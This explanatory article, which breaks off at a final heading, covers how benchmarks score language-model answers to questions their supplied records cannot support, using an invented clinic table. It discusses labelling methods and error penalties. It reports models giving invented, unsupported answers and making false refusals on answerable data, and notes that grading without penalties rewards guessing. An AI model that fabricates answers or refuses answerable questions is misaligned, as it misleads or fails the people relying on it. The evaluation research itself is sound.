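# Scoring language model answers to questions the data cannot support

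## What it means for data not to support an answer

People often use language models to answer questions about data they supply, such as a hospital database, a folder of policy reports or one patient's chart. Some questions have no answer in that data, perhaps because the figure exists only for another year or because the database has no column for it. A model can still produce a fluent reply, and Saxer, Aigner and colleagues (2025) warn in *Query Carefully* that users may mistake it for a correct result. They cite an earlier study of a commercial tool for querying databases in plain language, in which 20% of users' questions were problematic in some way. People who test models therefore include unanswerable questions on purpose, and must decide how to score a refusal, a partial answer or an invented one.

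A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers give to different models to compare them. A *reference answer* is the reply that the benchmark's creators consider correct and use to check a model's reply. A *rubric* is the written rule for awarding points. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) describes it as a set of scoring levels with explicit criteria for each. A *judge* is a language model that grades another model's replies in place of a person.

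### The clinic's table

Take an invented clinic that keeps a table of its appointments with three columns.

| Date | Department | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Physiotherapy | Attended |
| 3 March | Cardiology | Missed |
| 4 March | Physiotherapy | Missed |
| … | … | … |

The table has 540 rows for March, and 62 of them are marked "missed". If a manager asks how many appointments were missed in March, anyone can find the answer by counting those rows, even though no cell contains the number 62. If the manager then asks for the most common reason, the table can't provide an answer because the clinic never recorded the reasons.

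The *records* are the data or documents from which the answer has to come, here the table. A *supported question* is one whose answer is stated in the records or can be worked out from them. An *unsupported question* is one whose answer nobody can derive from the records, even if someone could make a good guess. For example, if 20 of the 62 missed appointments fell on a single day, a reader might guess that snow or a bus strike was the cause, but the table has no evidence for one over the other.

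The clearest case is a missing column. *SCARE* (2025), a benchmark built on electronic health records, has a class of "missing-column" questions, such as a request for an address when the database has no address field. Data can also be closely related to a question and still not answer it. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) includes questions that don't match the text's level of detail, such as one that asks for a city's average income when the text gives the salaries of two people. The clinic's table also can't answer questions about morning appointments, because it records dates but not times. In the Korean regional policy reports behind *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over long documents, a passage can cover the right indicator but give its value for the wrong year or district.

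All of this missing information could in principle be supplied, which separates these questions from ones that nobody can answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of questions that a model should decline, divides its questions into six scenarios. The "underspecified context" scenario covers questions that lack a needed detail and would become answerable with more context. The "answer unknown" scenario covers questions with no documented, generally agreed answer, which more detail would not make answerable. The manager's question about reasons belongs under "underspecified context" because it could be answered by counting if a column for reasons were added and filled in. Whether the clinic's patients will be more punctual in 2090 belongs under "answer unknown" because no extra column would answer it.

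### Five replies to one question

A model might respond to "What was the commonest reason?" in any of these ways:

- An invented reason: "Most of the patients forgot."
- A plain refusal: "I can't answer that."
- A hedge: "The table doesn't give reasons, but patients usually miss appointments because they forget or have no transport."
- A qualified answer: "The table doesn't give reasons. It does show 62 missed appointments in March, 31 of them in physiotherapy."
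- An answer with a probability: "Forgetting, with about 40% probability."

The invented reason is an *unsupported answer*, meaning a definite answer that the records do not back. It would be unsupported even if it were true. If the clinic later called its patients and learned that most had forgotten, the reply would be correct, but the model would still have had no grounds for it in the table.

The plain refusal is an *abstention*, a reply that declines to give a definite answer, for whatever reason. It is safe but uninformative, since the manager cannot tell from it whether the table lacks the information or the model failed to find it. *ABISS* (2026) tests systems that turn plain-language questions into database queries. When the database lacks what a question needs, it instructs the model to explain exactly what is missing and why that prevents an answer.

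A *hedge* admits the gap in the evidence but supplies adjacent or speculative information anyway. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, calls this partial abstention and gives the example of a model that cannot answer "but" supposes the answer might be such and such. A busy manager may well mistake what follows the "but", such as "forgetting or transport", for a finding about the clinic, when it is a generality about patients everywhere.

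A *qualified answer* gives the result that the records support and states what they do not support. It is probably the most useful of the five for the manager, because the physiotherapy figure shows where to start asking. Models may not readily give such answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports on a related case, questions that leave out whom or what they are about. Of 471 attempted answers, only 27 (5.7%) stated an assumption or noted the missing context before answering. The figure is suggestive at best for the clinic, where the detail is missing from the data rather than from the question.

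The reply with a probability is harder to classify. It names a reason, and the manager can see from the number not to rely on that reason too heavily. The 40% may be a sensible estimate if it reflects what the model has learned about clinics in general, but it cannot have come from the table.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, define a binary grader as one that gives each reply one point or zero, and always gives an abstention zero. They object that such grading imposes "a false right–wrong dichotomy", with no credit for a reply that expresses doubt appropriately or leaves out a dubious detail. The clinic's question fits this scheme even worse than their examples do, because their definition presupposes that some definite answer would earn the point. If the grader marks replies against the table, no definite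 answer about reasons can earn it, so an invented answer and a refusal both score zero. If it marks them against the actual reasons, an invented answer that happens to be correct scores higher than an honest refusal.

Making "the records do not say" the reference answer solves only part of the problem. The plain refusal is then marked right and the invention wrong, but the hedge and the qualified answer both open with the same true sentence about the table. A grader that looks only for that sentence passes both replies, including the speculation, while one that allows nothing beyond it fails both, even though anyone can check the 62 missed appointments. The reply with a probability doesn't mention that the information is missing, so it fails alongside the flat invention, and the model gets no credit for signalling doubt.

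Adding a class for abstentions helps somewhat. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) sorts replies into accurate answers, errors, and abstentions, in which the model does not guess. A plain refusal counts as an abstention, but a hedged answer fits none of the classes because it abstains and guesses in the same sentence. Kalai and colleagues, who use the same three classes, acknowledge this limitation. They call their scheme deliberately simple and would like evaluations to handle phrases such as "I would guess" as well.

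### Four outcomes and the terms for scoring them

Two facts matter about each reply that isn't mixed: whether the records support an answer to the question, and whether the model gave a definite answer.

| | Model gives a definite answer | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported question** | Attempted answer (right or wrong) | False refusal |
| **Unsupported question** | Unsupported answer | Correct abstention |

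In the clinic example, "62" and "58" are both attempted answers to the question about March, one right and one wrong. "The table doesn't show how many" would be a *false refusal*, an abstention on a supported question. If the manager asks about reasons, "Most of the patients forgot" is the unsupported answer and "I can't answer that" is the correct abstention. Names for these cells vary between papers. Muhamed and colleagues call the unsupported answer a missed refusal, and Wen and colleagues call needless abstention over-abstention. Wen and colleagues also split the attempted answers into right and wrong, which turns four cells into five. They don't split the answers to questions that a model should decline, because any such answer counts as incorrect.

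Mixed replies, such as qualified answers and hedges, can be scored differently from one study to another. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly enough to include caveats and partial answers, so a qualified answer counts as an abstention and a hedge may well count as one too. *MARO* codes clean refusals, hedges and answers separately.

*Coverage* is the share of questions that a model answers instead of abstaining. It counts every answer, whether or not the data support it, so it is a poor measure of a model's quality by itself. On a test where half the questions are unsupported, a model that answers everything has 100% coverage, and at least half of its answers are made up.

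A scoring rule assigns points to each outcome. In the usual notation, a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points, the *error penalty*. A model with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Answering therefore has the higher expected score when *p* is above the *threshold*, *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*), which is one half for a penalty of 1 and three quarters for a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues, who argue for penalties as a way to stop rewarding guesses, call a rubric *open* when the model is given the scoring rule with the question. A *closed rubric* is one that testers apply without telling the model what it is.

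### Missing knowledge, false premises and refusals for safety

A model may decline a question, or should push back on it, for reasons other than missing data. Graders who don't separate these cases from questions the data cannot support will give credit for the wrong behavior.

A question the data cannot support is most easily confused with one the model is unable to answer. Suppose the clinic's table has 50,000 rows and the model cannot reliably count the missed appointments. The answer is in the records, but the model cannot get it. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "data uncertainty", where ambiguity or missing information leaves a question without a unique answer, from "model uncertainty", where an answer exists but is beyond the model. The difference affects what the user should do next. To count the missed appointments, the user should use a database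 query or a stronger model. No model can find the reasons for them in the table, so somebody has to telephone the patients. A user who is told only "I don't know" cannot tell which situation applies.

Ren and colleagues tested whether 18 models could distinguish uncertainty in the data from their own limits. The models received only the text of each question, with no records attached, and had to answer or name the source of their uncertainty. The scores are F1 scores, which run up to 100 and are high only when a model catches most of the relevant cases without flagging many others. On questions that called for factual knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 at recognising data uncertainty and 29.0 at recognising its own limits, while GPT-4o scored 78.2 and 66.6. On reasoning problems, the version of a large Qwen3 model without extended reasoning scored 84.8 at recognising its own limits, and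 the version with it scored 0.0. Ren and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason at length come to expect a solution and, when they fail to find one, tend to attribute the failure to the question. In the clinic, that tendency would lead a model to say confidently that a table doesn't show a number when it does, a false refusal that would look like scrupulous honesty.

A question with a false premise is different because the records contradict what it assumes. An example is "Why did nobody miss a physiotherapy appointment in March?" when 31 people did. The right reply corrects the manager, while replying only that the records contain no explanation would leave the mistake uncorrected. Muhamed and colleagues grade for this distinction. A model in their test has to refuse with a code for the specific defect, and a refusal that cites missing information when the premise is false does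 not count as correct.

The boundary between a false premise and missing data is less clear than the codes imply. Muhamed and colleagues illustrate a false premise with a question about a company's non-existent "Mars division". Saxer and colleagues classify a similar question, a request for genes overexpressed in "Martian cancer tissues", under missing values, as a shortfall in the data. Both classifications are reasonable. If someone asks the clinic about dermatology and the table has no dermatology rows, the premise is false if the table covers every department, and the data are incomplete if it does not. The benchmark writer and the model both need to know which case applies.

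Last, a model may refuse because answering could do harm. If the clinic's table also held patients' names and a stranger asked who had missed a psychiatry appointment, the records would support an answer, but a model might rightly withhold it. Sources differ on what to call this. The International Network uses "refusals" only for replies that a model declines to give because of safeguards, and Kirichenko and colleagues likewise distinguish refusals based on policy or safety from abstention under uncertainty. Wen and colleagues call both abstention and classify cases by whether the cause is the query, the model's knowledge, or human values.

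Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, used the same three causes and found that they are not fully separate inside a model. When they altered a small model's internal activity to raise or lower abstention for one cause, abstention for the others also shifted. A model trained to be more cautious about harm might conceivably also decline ordinary questions about data more often. In the two-by-two table, a safety refusal on a supported question counts as a false refusal, which makes a cautious model look as if it misjudged the data. The simplest precaution is to exclude questions likely to prompt safety refusals from the set.

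## How a benchmark establishes that a question cannot be answered

Proving that the clinic's table cannot support an answer is harder than proving that it can, which only requires producing the answer. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a question as answerable if some database query exists whose results yield the correct answer. A question is then unanswerable only if no query works, and nobody can try every possible query.

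Benchmark creators use indirect methods to label a question unanswerable. They may delete a needed fact, remove the right option from a multiple-choice list, search the records and document that they found no answer, or ask people to write questions that a text doesn't answer. Any of these methods can produce a wrong label. If the records do contain an answer to a question labelled unsupported, the benchmark penalises a model for giving that answer and rewards it for declining to answer.

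### Writing questions that resemble answerable ones

The best-known example of the first method is SQuAD 2.0, a reading test. In the previous version, every answer was a phrase in the accompanying paragraph, so a system could pick the phrase that seemed most related without checking that it answered the question. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, paid online workers to write questions that could not be answered from the paragraph, and added 53,775 of them.

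The workers had to write questions relevant to the paragraph, since otherwise a system could spot the unsupported ones by their lack of shared words. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, and then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act. A worker asked for the name of the treaty, and a careless reader would give the name of the Act. About half of all wrong answers to the unsupported questions, from people and machines alike, exactly matched the plausible phrase.

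Automatic methods produced much easier questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues tried pairing existing questions with other paragraphs from the same article, and also changing names, numbers and adjectives by rule. The best system they tested scored 83.0 and 89.6 on those two sets, against 67.6 on the questions that people had written. (These are F1 scores, which here measure word overlap with the reference answer and give full marks for abstaining on an unsupported question.)

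People sometimes mislabel questions, though. When Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 questions labeled unsupported, they found that the paragraph did answer 7 of them. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be between 3% and 14%. A perfect reader would lose points on these questions, and a gap of a few points between two strong models could come from bad labels. Label errors can also hide progress. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports that scaling from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters brought only weak gains on AbstentionBench, and attributes this partly to noise in the benchmark's labels.

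### Deleting the needed fact

The second method starts from a supported question and removes whatever supports it. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) does this with 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives examples in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver has to infer the rules and translate new phrases. In the Pali puzzle, two of the questions need the word *hoti* ("is"), which appears in only one example, so removing that example leaves both questions unanswerable. The intact puzzle makes a good control because it differs from the altered one in a single example.

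Deleting an example does not make a question unanswerable if the same fact appears elsewhere. Majmudar and Filatova therefore looked for words that were needed for some question and occurred in only one example. They then deleted the example whose loss would affect the most questions. They call the number of questions affected the Question Damage Score. In 7 of the 53 puzzles, no single deletion affected any question.

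Even in the other 46, the label is approximate. The count treats each written word as a unit, but a solver may be able to rebuild a missing word from a stem or an ending that recurs in other examples. Majmudar and Filatova gave the puzzles to three leading models with explicit instructions to abstain when the information was insufficient. The models rarely abstained and often gave correct answers to the altered puzzles. A score can't distinguish between two explanations for such an answer. The model may have inferred it from the remaining examples, which would mean that the question is still supported and the label is wrong. Or it may have remembered the published puzzle, in which case the label is right and the model gave an unsupported answer that happens to be true.

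Synthetic problems avoid some of this doubt. Majmudar and Filatova describe TreeCut, a set of arithmetic problems that a program generates, each from a tree of quantities and the relations between them. There is only one path to the answer, so cutting a link on that path makes the problem provably unsolvable. This method doesn't work for real documents, because nobody has such a tree for them.

*FaithRL* (2026) applies deletion to questions that need facts from several documents. One chain of questions first identifies an artist, Freddie Mercury, and then asks for the year he died. Deleting the document with the date would leave the question unsupported, although many models would know the answer from training. The procedure for the test sets never deletes the document for the first step, and it keeps the remaining documents closely related to the question so that a model can't detect the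 deletion from missing keywords. *FaithRL* then filters the candidate questions, partly by sampling 32 reasoning paths for each. A right answer on any path would be a reason to doubt that the question is unanswerable, though the model might have remembered the answer from training.

A benchmark can also delete an answer by accident. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) uses 800 pairs of SQuAD 2.0 questions, with one supported and one unsupported question about the same paragraph in each pair. It cuts paragraphs off at 150 words, which can remove the answer to the supported question, so it keeps that question only if the official answer still appears verbatim at its original position. An earlier, weaker check could pass a question whose answer had been cut off if the same words appeared elsewhere in the paragraph.

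Removing all the documents is the safest way to ensure that a question cannot be answered, but it makes the test trivial. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) found that all 97 unsupported questions in one part of a public competition came with empty reference passages. A program could get a perfect score on them by replying "I don't know" whenever the passage was empty. The paper recommends adding irrelevant passages, which a real search tends to return.

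### Removing the right option

The creators of a multiple-choice test can make a question unanswerable by removing the correct option and leaving the question unchanged. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark called ArcticAbstain. A language model extracted one main finding from each of a set of research papers about the Arctic, and a second model wrote a question about each finding. Other models checked that the paper supported the answer and wrote four wrong options. The paper had to contradict each wrong option, because a claim that it merely didn't mention could still be true.

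Every question then appeared in two conditions. In the answer-present condition, the model chose between the right answer, three wrong ones and "I abstain from answering". In the answer-absent condition, a fourth wrong option replaced the right answer. Wilcox and colleagues gave eight models 194 questions in both conditions, three times each, and recorded 9,312 responses. They call abstaining when the right option is present *false abstention*, and choosing a wrong option when the right one is missing *false commitment*.

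| Model | False abstention | False commitment | Rise in abstention when the right option is removed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 98.5% | 1.5 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 97.9% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 91.4% | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 89.7% | 3.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 53.1% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 52.5% | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 49.0% | 2.5 |
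| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 25.9% | 11.1 |

The models differ greatly in how often they abstain, but removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. After correction for testing eight models, the rise was statistically significant only for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. Astra's low rate of false commitment is less impressive given that, in the paired condition, it also abstained on most of the questions whose right answer was on the list.

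Astra's abstentions may still have been sensible. The published rates imply that Astra was right about nine times in ten when the correct option was present and it chose an answer. Terra, which always chose an answer, was right about half the time. This pattern would make sense if Astra abstained mostly when it lacked information about the finding, regardless of the options.

Removing the correct option does not make a question unsupported. If the manager asks how many appointments were missed in March and offers only 55, 58, 65 and 70, the table still supports the answer 62. The right reply is "none of these", and a model that gives it may also be able to give the correct number. Wilcox and colleagues say that the source paper still answers the question in both conditions, and that their test measures the rejection of invalid options rather than spontaneous abstention in open-ended work.

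The models also see neither the source paper nor any records in either condition, so they must rely on what they learned in training. A model whose training data did not include a finding has the same reason to abstain in both conditions, yet the benchmark counts abstaining as an error in the first and a success in the second. A test of support would have to supply the paper, once with the relevant passage and once without it.

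The labels also depend on the wrong options really being wrong. No expert in Arctic science reviewed the questions, and Wilcox and colleagues did not measure how many errors remain. If a supposedly wrong option were true, the benchmark would record a correct answer as a false commitment.

### Searching the records and finding nothing

The methods so far create unsupported questions on purpose. Real users also ask questions that the records happen not to answer. To identify these, annotators search a collection of documents and label a question unsupported if they find no answer. Notes on the search terms and documents they tried, such as those in *MARO*, allow others to check the work.

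An "unanswerable" label is only as reliable as the search behind it. In the SemEval competition, annotators used automatic retrieval and manual searches. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* warns that these tools can miss relevant material, especially for broad questions such as how to open a small business, where the evidence is scattered or worded differently. A system may then lose points for finding material the annotators missed. The paper recommends that experts who know the whole collection check the answers.

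A question labelled unanswerable may have an answer outside the documents that the annotators searched. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) re-examined 800 questions in six languages that two earlier datasets had labelled unanswerable, checking whether sources beyond the one Wikipedia article supplied could answer them. Some were simple factual questions whose answers were available on the web, but the retrieval step had failed to find the right article. Their labels were correct for the supplied article but not for the web, so a benchmark has to specify which collection its labels refer to.

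Annotators also need a rule for questions that the data only partly answer. According to *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025), the paper introducing Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, found no relevant passage for about 50.5% of a sample of queries and only a partial answer for another 14.7% or so, and labelled both groups unanswerable. Scoring against that label would penalise a qualified answer to a query in the second group.

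### When an empty search means "none"

If a clinic's appointment table has no dermatology rows and a manager asks whether anyone missed a dermatology appointment, the right answer is "no" only if the table covers every department. Otherwise the answer is unknown. The search comes back empty in both cases, so it can't show alone whether the question can be answered. Database researchers call it the *closed-world assumption* when a missing fact counts as false, and the *open-world assumption* when it stays unknown.

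*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) allows the answer "no" only if the records are complete for the whole scope of the question, such as a period or a set of departments. The condition is *S*(*q*) ⊆ *S*(*E*), where *S*(*q*) is the scope of the question and *S*(*E*) is the scope that the evidence covers completely. In the paper's example, someone asks whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. If the phrase is missing from the official index of all titles, the answer is no. If it is missing from the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer remains unknown. The same is true if it is missing from a complete index of the main track, because the paper could have been in another track.

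CROWN-QA tests whether models can distinguish questions whose answer is "no" from questions whose answer is "unknown". Its main part has 2,500 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair have the same question and the same listed facts, none of which supports a "yes". In one example, the evidence covers the whole scope of the question, so the right answer is "no". In the other, the evidence is either partial or complete only for a different scope, so the right answer is "unknown". A model that always abstains or always answers "no" therefore fails half of the examples.

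Min and colleagues tested three fairly small models with several prompts. One prompt required the model to fill in a *completeness certificate*, a form with three fields for the scope of the question, the scope and completeness of the evidence, and whether the evidence covered the question. The table compares this prompt with a plain one and with one that included an explanation of the rule and an instruction to reason step by step.

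| Model and prompt | Wrongly said "no" | Wrongly said "unknown" | Both members of the pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, plain | 37.2% | 21.6% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, rule and reasoning | 27.9% | 4.4% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, certificate | 20.4% | 14.0% | 66.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plain | 40.8% | 11.8% | 47.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, rule and reasoning | 12.4% | 7.8% | 79.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, certificate | 13.3% | 11.0% | 75.8% |
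| Gemma-4-12B, plain | 76.0% | 0.9% | 23.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B, rule and reasoning | 24.8% | 4.9% | 70.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B, certificate | 55.6% | 1.9% | 42.6% |

With the plain prompt, all three models were more likely to say "no" without grounds than to withhold a justified "no". Gemma got both members right in 23.2% of pairs, slightly below the 25% expected from coin flips. Explaining the rule and asking for reasoning helped all three. The certificate helped less reliably, but it showed where the models went wrong. In 45% to 72% of the incorrect certificates, depending on the model, the first mistake was in the evidence field, where the model misjudged the scope or completeness of the evidence.

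The hardest examples were those in which only the type of source indicated whether it was complete, with no phrase such as "this is the full list". Across the four main prompts, the models correctly replied "unknown" for at most 28% of the partial sources of this kind. The problem persisted in a second part of the benchmark, 533 sets of questions about real conference proceedings and drug labels. With the certificate prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly said "no" in 95.5% of cases when it had the full title lists of two conference collections, but correctly said "unknown" in only 12.0% when it had just some of the titles. Larger models may well do better, but whichever model is tested, benchmark creators who treat every empty search as proof that a question is unsupported will mark a justified "no" as an error.

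Completeness matters for supported questions too. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, includes a question about which supplier held a safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. *DRNOISE* notes that tasks that involve selecting, ranking or adding up need a defined list of candidates and records that are complete enough. Otherwise, a supplier that seems not to qualify might only be missing some paperwork, and there might be more than one right answer.

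A program can do part of this checking. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) presents a system that holds AI agents to declared rules, one of which lists the types of source that a decision requires. If a required type is missing, the program blocks the decision. Salas notes that the program can detect when a declared type of source is absent, but not whether a source that is present covers the case at hand or whether the list is complete. A program could likewise confirm that the clinic's table has no "reason" column. If the table had a "notes" column, somebody would still have to read the notes to learn whether they give reasons.

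Salas's own tests show how much depends on the list. On cases written for the system, the program blocked all 12 runs with a missing source and none of the 120 complete ones. Salas then had AI agents, working in separate sessions, write and review 30 new sets of documents. The program blocked all 23 sets that the reviewers judged incomplete, but also all 7 that they judged complete, so it did no better than a program that blocks everything. With so few complete sets, the failure rate is uncertain, but a benchmark that used such a check to assign labels would risk labeling many supported questions as unsupported.

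### The wording shortcut

A benchmark with perfect labels can still fail as a test if the unsupported questions are worded differently from the supported ones. A model could then learn which questions to decline from their phrasing, without using the records. This *wording shortcut* can arise whenever the two kinds of question come from different writers, websites or templates.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) introduces SelfAware, a dataset that includes 1,032 questions that three analysts all independently judged unanswerable. These came from 2,858 candidates collected from sites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks. SelfAware also includes 2,337 answerable questions from three existing question-answering datasets, chosen for being closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones to try to match the topics.

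The answerable and unanswerable questions still differed in wording. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) trained a simple classifier on only the words of each question, ignoring their order, and it reached an AUROC of 0.87. AUROC is the probability that the classifier rates a random unanswerable question as more likely to be unanswerable than a random answerable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same kind of classifier reached only 0.59 on CREPE, where all the questions come from one Reddit forum and some rest on false premises.

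Classifiers that read a language model's internal activity detected unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware and 0.69 to 0.73 on CREPE. Wagner concludes that most of the near-perfect result was specific to SelfAware. CREPE's false premises may also be harder to detect than SelfAware's speculative questions, so differences in wording may not explain the whole drop.

Wagner's word-based classifier is an example of a *question-only test*. The tester hides the records, tries to predict from the question alone whether the records support it, and compares the result with chance. A result well above chance means that a model could do well on the benchmark without reading the records. The test is easy to run, and even careful benchmarks can fail it. On *CivicBench* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a set of questions about city data, question-only prediction was perfect.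 The problem is milder in SQuAD 2.0, where many unsupported questions have distinctive cues, such as a jumble of names from the paragraph, according to an earlier analysis cited in *Explainable Semantic Text Relations*.

A high score is hard to interpret when every question concerns the same database. Song and colleagues trained a classifier that can refuse a question about a hospital database before the agent runs any queries. Such a classifier may rely on how the question is phrased, but it may also have learned from its training questions what the database contains, which is legitimate knowledge. Testing it on a second database with different columns would help distinguish between these two explanations.

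The surest way to keep a model from using a question's wording to tell whether it can be answered is to ask the same question twice, once with records that support an answer and once with records that don't. A classifier given only the question then gets the same input for both labels and can't beat chance. CROWN-QA uses such pairs, and a benchmark made by deletion also has them if it includes the original version of every altered item. Pairs that share a paragraph but use different questions, like the 800 from SQuAD 2.0, rule out clues in the paragraph, though the question's wording could still be a clue.

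## How points for answers, errors and abstentions change the incentive to guess

With correct labels, a grader can tell which replies are right, but benchmark designers still have to decide how many points each reply earns. That choice can change how later models behave, even if the models have no goal of scoring well, because developers train and select models partly by their test scores. If a version that guesses outscores one that admits ignorance, a developer who chooses by score will keep the version that guesses.

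### When answering pays

Under the usual scoring rule, a model with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Answering therefore pays when *p* − *L* + *pL* > 0, which rearranges to *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, and so to

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

The right-hand side is the threshold, *t*. Benchmark creators can also choose the threshold first and solve for the penalty, which gives *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

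| Error penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Expected score of an answer with a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 |

(*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the 2025 preprint from OpenAI, pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

With no penalty for errors, the threshold is zero, so guessing never has a lower expected score than abstaining. OpenAI's preprint proves this for any binary grader (one point or none, and none for abstaining). Some answer must be right, and the list of plausible answers is finite, so at least one of them has a probability above zero. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, while abstaining scores exactly zero. For example, a model that knows nothing about 365 strangers can expect about one point if it guesses all their birthdays, but gets none if it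 always says "I don't know". In the preprint's example, the prompt asked DeepSeek-V3 for a researcher's birthday only if the model knew it. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

The proof doesn't cover unsupported questions graded against the records, where no definite answer can earn the point. There *p* is zero, and any penalty makes abstaining the better choice. But a model often can't be sure whether the records support an answer. If it gives probability *s* to the records supporting an answer, and probability *q* to its answer being right in that case, then *p* = *s* × *q*. Suppose the clinic's table had a "notes" column, and a model was 80% sure that the notes settled a question and 90% sure of its reading if they did. Its chance of being right would be 72%, so answering would have a higher expected score than abstaining with a penalty of 1 but not with a penalty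 of 3. With no penalty, doubt about the records would never be a reason to abstain. A search tool doesn't remove the problem, according to the preprint, because guessing is still rewarded whenever the search fails.

Instead of penalising errors, a benchmark can give *t* points for each abstention and 0 for each error. Answering then has an expected score of *p* and abstaining a certain score of *t*, so the threshold is the same. The totals also rank models in the same order. With *R* right answers and *W* wrong ones out of *N* questions, the total is

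*R* + *t*(*N* − *R* − *W*) = *tN* + (1 − *t*)(*R* − *LW*).

The last bracket is the total under the penalty rule. The benchmark fixes everything else, so the two totals rise and fall together.

With a threshold of 90%, a program that abstains on every question scores 0 under the penalty rule and 90% under the credit rule, which a casual reader might mistake for an excellent result. The credit rule also shrinks the gaps between models, which matters if someone averages the score with scores from other tests.

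### Older versions of the rule

The same threshold is older than language models. C. K. Chow, in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), derived it for machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters and can "reject" an unclear one instead of naming it. Chow's reject rule compares the probability of the likeliest class with a cutoff that depends on three costs, those of an error (*C*ₑ), a rejection (*C*ᵣ) and a correct answer (*C*꜀). The machine should name the class if its probability is at least

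1 − (*C*ᵣ − *C*꜀)/(*C*ₑ − *C*꜀).

A cost is a score with its sign reversed, so the costs are *L* for an error, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a correct answer. Putting these into the formula gives 1 − 1/(1 + *L*), or *L*/(1 + *L*).

Some exams for people also deduct points for wrong answers, a practice called negative marking. OpenAI lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE, the American AMC mathematics contests, and earlier forms of the SAT and GRE among the exams that penalise errors or once did. The penalties tend to be mild. Deducting a quarter of a point on a question with five options sets the threshold for answering at 20% confidence, which is the chance that a blind guess is right. A student who can rule out even one option has a 25% chance and gains on average by guessing. Such a penalty removes the expected gain from blind guessing, but it does little to discourage answers that people only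 half believe.

### One hundred questions, two models

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A answers everything and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on the other 30. Their scores per question depend on the penalty for wrong answers.

| Error penalty *L* | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
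| 3 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| 9 | −3.00 | −0.80 |

Model A scores higher than Model B only if the penalty for an error is less than 0.2 points, because A has 5 more right answers and 25 more wrong ones. If the models differ only in that A guessed on 30 questions where B abstained, then one in six of those guesses was right. At a penalty of 0.2, guesses with that accuracy break even, so the models tie.

A model's score is positive when the share of attempted questions it answers correctly is above the threshold. Model B was right on 55 of the 70 questions it attempted, or 79%, so its score is positive at the 75% threshold and negative at the 90% one. A heavier penalty isn't automatically better, because with a penalty of 9, a useless program that abstained on every question would beat both models.

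The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer can do. A nurse who acts on an invented dose may harm a patient, while a clinic manager who checks every figure anyway loses only a minute. OpenAI's preprint accepts that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but calls this impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. It proposes stating the threshold in each question's instructions, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary.

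The reason to state the error penalty is that neither model is best at every penalty, since A scores higher at 0 and B scores higher at 1. If the instructions give the penalty, a single model could answer everything at 0 and withhold its weaker guesses at 1, matching the better of the two each time. The preprint calls this ability *behavioral calibration* and suggests testing for it by comparing accuracy and error rates at several thresholds. Whether current models adjust to a stated penalty is a separate, empirical question.

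### What popular benchmarks reward

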